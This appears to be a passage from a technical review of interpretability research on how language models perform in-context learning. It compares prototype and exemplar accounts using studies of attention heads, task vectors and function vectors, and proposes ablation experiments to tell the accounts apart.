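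The largest effect is also hard to interpret. When the demonstrations' text was cut off from their colons, the model did 12.7 points worse than with no demonstrations, so this cut must do more than withhold information. It may produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training. Nearly half of the damage appeared only when the cut extended into the upper half of the layers, where the encoding should already be complete. Cho and colleagues call their circuit dominant but acknowledge that other mechanisms run alongside it. The cuts show that these connections are important, but not that they would be enough on their own.

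### Does a label position store a sentence or only its class?

Gao and Gao distinguish what an attention head matches from what it copies. The key at an earlier position determines that position's match score, and the value is the vector the head copies from it. They studied base versions of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mostly on two-class tasks with arbitrary labels.

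In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the correct label's margin by 7.18. Gao and Gao then kept the original prompt but replaced only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 with those from the swapped prompt. This reproduced 86% of the drop.

Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87, mainly by changing the keys at the label positions. A label position therefore holds the label as its value and information about the preceding sentence as its key. About ninety attention heads in the upper layers compare the query with these keys. Disabling twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74, more than its normal value of 0.68, while disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect.

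Gao and Gao argue that a demonstration's sentence affects the answer only through its class. When they replaced a demonstration's sentence with another from the same class, the margin changed by only 0.08 on average. If every demonstration of a class has nearly the same key, the heads cannot give more weight to the query's closest neighbour. The prototype, exemplar and 1-NN rules would also agree on these keys, since each class would be almost a single point.

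But an average near zero is weak evidence for this. A random replacement is about as likely to be closer to the query as farther away, so under an exemplar rule, gains and losses would mostly cancel. The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.07 to 0.23 over 168 prompts, so the change on a single prompt had a standard deviation of about 1. The particular sentence seems to matter a lot on individual prompts. A more informative test would be whether the margin rises when the new sentence is closer to the query than the old one.

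Another result fits averaging better than summing similarities. When longer prompts contained more matching demonstrations, the heads tended to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among them. For example, one head's total attention to matching labels was 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine. But the prompts did not add examples to one class while holding the other constant, so this doesn't show how the model would treat a larger class.

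The model also depends on labels repeating in the prompt. It gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao trace this partly to early heads that detect whether any label has appeared before. Without the signal from these heads, the later heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and the model often produces neither label. Prototype and exemplar rules don't require repeated labels, since both can classify from one example per class.

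### Examples that depend on one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of connections sufficient for in-context learning. They gave Gemma-2 2B three or ten examples of each of five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport. To disable a connection, they replaced the keys and values passing along it with those from a prompt of random words in the same format. This disrupts the model less than deleting the connection, because the format stays intact.

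In the simplest circuit Bakalova and colleagues tried, each example's output attends to its own input, and the end of the prompt attends to the outputs and the query. With all other connections between different parts of the prompt disabled, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Adding connections between examples raised this to at least 90% on all five tasks with ten examples. The same circuits also reached 90% in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The researchers conclude that the lower layers represent each example in the context of earlier ones, and higher layers then combine these representations.

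Context becomes more important when the examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this example fits both the past-tense task and the copying task. When seven of ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was still 95% accurate, but the simplest circuit was 56% accurate. Adding more connections between examples raised the circuit's accuracy to 90%.

The researchers then replaced the activations of the three unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt where every example was unambiguous. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the replacements came from the correct task. An unambiguous example therefore seems to work differently when the model processes it alongside ambiguous ones. A prototype or exemplar rule that gives each example a fixed vector cannot explain this dependence on the other examples.

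Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether attention from the end of the prompt favours examples similar to the query. They replaced the keys or queries in these connections with ones from other valid prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that attention does not favour similar examples in these tasks, unlike in the circuit Cho and colleagues propose.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Every country and capital in a prompt illustrates the same relation, so "France, Paris" is as useful as "Japan, Tokyo" whatever the query is. In classification, examples carry different labels, and the model has to choose between them according to the query. Accuracy is also a fairly insensitive measure here. The researchers chose tasks on which the model scored 88% to 100%, so moderate changes in the logits might not alter many answers.

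### Task vectors and function vectors

If all the examples illustrate the same relation, a model could compress them into one vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argue that this is often what happens: the model computes a task vector from the demonstrations and uses it to process the query. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Build many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →".
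2. Record the vector at the last arrow in a chosen layer and average it over the prompts.
3. Give the model a new word and an arrow without any examples, and insert the average at the arrow in the same layer.

If a model can perform the task when a task vector replaces the demonstrations, the vector must contain enough information to specify the task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) averages over 100 prompts with 60 examples each and measures accuracy at different layers to choose where to insert the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model performs nearly as well with it as with the demonstrations, and better than with neither.

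Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They select the attention heads whose outputs most increase the probability of the correct answer when copied from a normal prompt into one with shuffled examples. They average each head's output at the last token over many prompts, and the sum of these averages is the function vector. They then add the vector to the model's activations in a new prompt. Adding it in late layers has almost no effect. Their tests suggest that the vector does more than raise the probability of certain words.

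Bakalova and colleagues found that the attention heads that produce function vectors mostly carry information from the examples' outputs to the end of the prompt. A function vector therefore comes largely from the aggregation step in their circuit.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that vectors that transfer a task to a new prompt tend to form only at certain tokens, such as the colon before the answer. It also reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

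Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more general limit. They argue that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, with input x\* and output y\* that are weighted sums of the original ones:

x\* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and y\* = Σ βᵢyᵢ.

For transformers with linear attention, Dong and colleagues derive that a task vector acts like a single demonstration (x\*, y\*). One gradient step on that demonstration predicts y\*(x\*·q) for a query q, up to a constant. The output is a multiple of y\* for every query, so a single task vector cannot represent a task whose outputs point in several independent directions. Dong and colleagues constructed "bijection" tasks that have such outputs and found that task vectors also failed on these tasks in real language models. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with demonstrations improved performance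 on a range of tasks.

### Is a task vector a class prototype?

Two-class classification avoids this limit because a single number can represent either label, as +1 or −1. If each weight βᵢ is yᵢ/n, then y\* is 1 and x\* is the label-weighted mean from Frei and Vardi's classifier, which is half the difference between the prototypes when the classes are the same size. If the weights are equal instead, x\* is the average of all the demonstrations and, for classes of the same size, y\* is 0, so the vector doesn't indicate which class has which label. Whether a task vector summarises the prototypes therefore depends on the weights. In the linear networks that Dong and colleagues analyse, the weights that form task vectors depend on an example's position, not its label, so they would not reliably produce the difference between prototypes.

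The usual procedure averages over all prompts, regardless of the query's correct answer, so it does not produce a class prototype either. If two classes are equally common, averaging the last-token vectors gives the midpoint between the class averages that Hidden Calibration would compute from the same vectors. This midpoint favours neither class, so later layers must combine it with information from the new query.

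The vector is better described as a "task summary", since it can specify what the labels are and what they apply to. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that task vectors appear to encode "abstract task information" that doesn't depend on specific examples. But averaging over many prompts also removes anything that depended on a particular query, including any preference for similar demonstrations. A task vector's success therefore isn't evidence against an exemplar rule in ordinary prompts, where later layers can still attend to every demonstration.

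### Removing, duplicating and replacing examples

Attention over label positions can produce prototype-like answers without storing a prototype. It can either spread its weight widely over the demonstrations, as the earlier derivation for wide kernels shows, or read from positions where earlier layers have already mixed demonstrations of the same class, as in the small networks of Lutz and colleagues. Researchers can test whether the model depends on individual examples or only on averages by changing a few demonstrations and observing the response.

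In the six-point example from the first section, class A has demonstrations at −3, −1 and 4, class B has them at 5, 6 and 7, and the query is at 3.2. The table shows how each rule labels the query after a change to class A.

| Change to class A | Prototype | Exemplar, h = 1 | Exemplar, h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | B |
| Remove 4 | B | B | B |
| Remove −3 | A | A | B |
| Duplicate 4 | A | A | A |
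| Duplicate all three examples | B | A | A |
| Replace −3 and 4 with two examples at 0.5 | B | B | B |

Removing the most distant example, −3, helps A under the prototype rule because it moves A's average from 0 to 1.5, but it can only reduce A's summed similarity. Duplicating all of A's examples doubles the sum and leaves the average unchanged. An exemplar rule that divides each sum by the number of examples would also ignore the duplication, and it could also favour A more after a distant example is removed. The replacement in the last row avoids this ambiguity because it preserves both the average and the number of examples. It cannot affect the prototype rule, but it changes the narrow exemplar rule's answer from A to B.

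Yu and Ananiadou tested the effect of removing demonstrations from prompts that had two to four per class and where "foo" was always the correct answer. In nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, removing a "foo" demonstration reduced accuracy and removing a "bar" demonstration increased it. The two changes together averaged about 14 percentage points in Llama and 5 in GPT-J. They attribute this to a class receiving less total attention when it has fewer demonstrations.

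The prototype rule predicts the same pattern, because an average of fewer random examples tends to lie farther from the query. Removing random examples is therefore a poor way to distinguish averaging from retrieval.

Duplicating all the demonstrations of one class would be more informative, because exact copies leave that class's average unchanged. A shift towards the duplicated class would suggest that the model adds up votes, though it could also come from a separate preference for common labels. The order of the demonstrations would also need to be controlled, since Gao and Gao found that reordering them moved the margin by more than 1 on half of their prompts.

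The most direct test would apply the idea behind the earlier outlier prompts to the keys at the label positions and leave the values unchanged. Researchers could move one demonstration's key towards the query and another key from the same class by the same amount in the opposite direction, which keeps the class's average key the same. A prototype rule on those keys then predicts no change, while a narrow exemplar rule predicts a shift towards that class. These edits would have to cover the layers where the heads read the keys. A suitable control would be shifts of equal size in random directions, again in opposite pairs.
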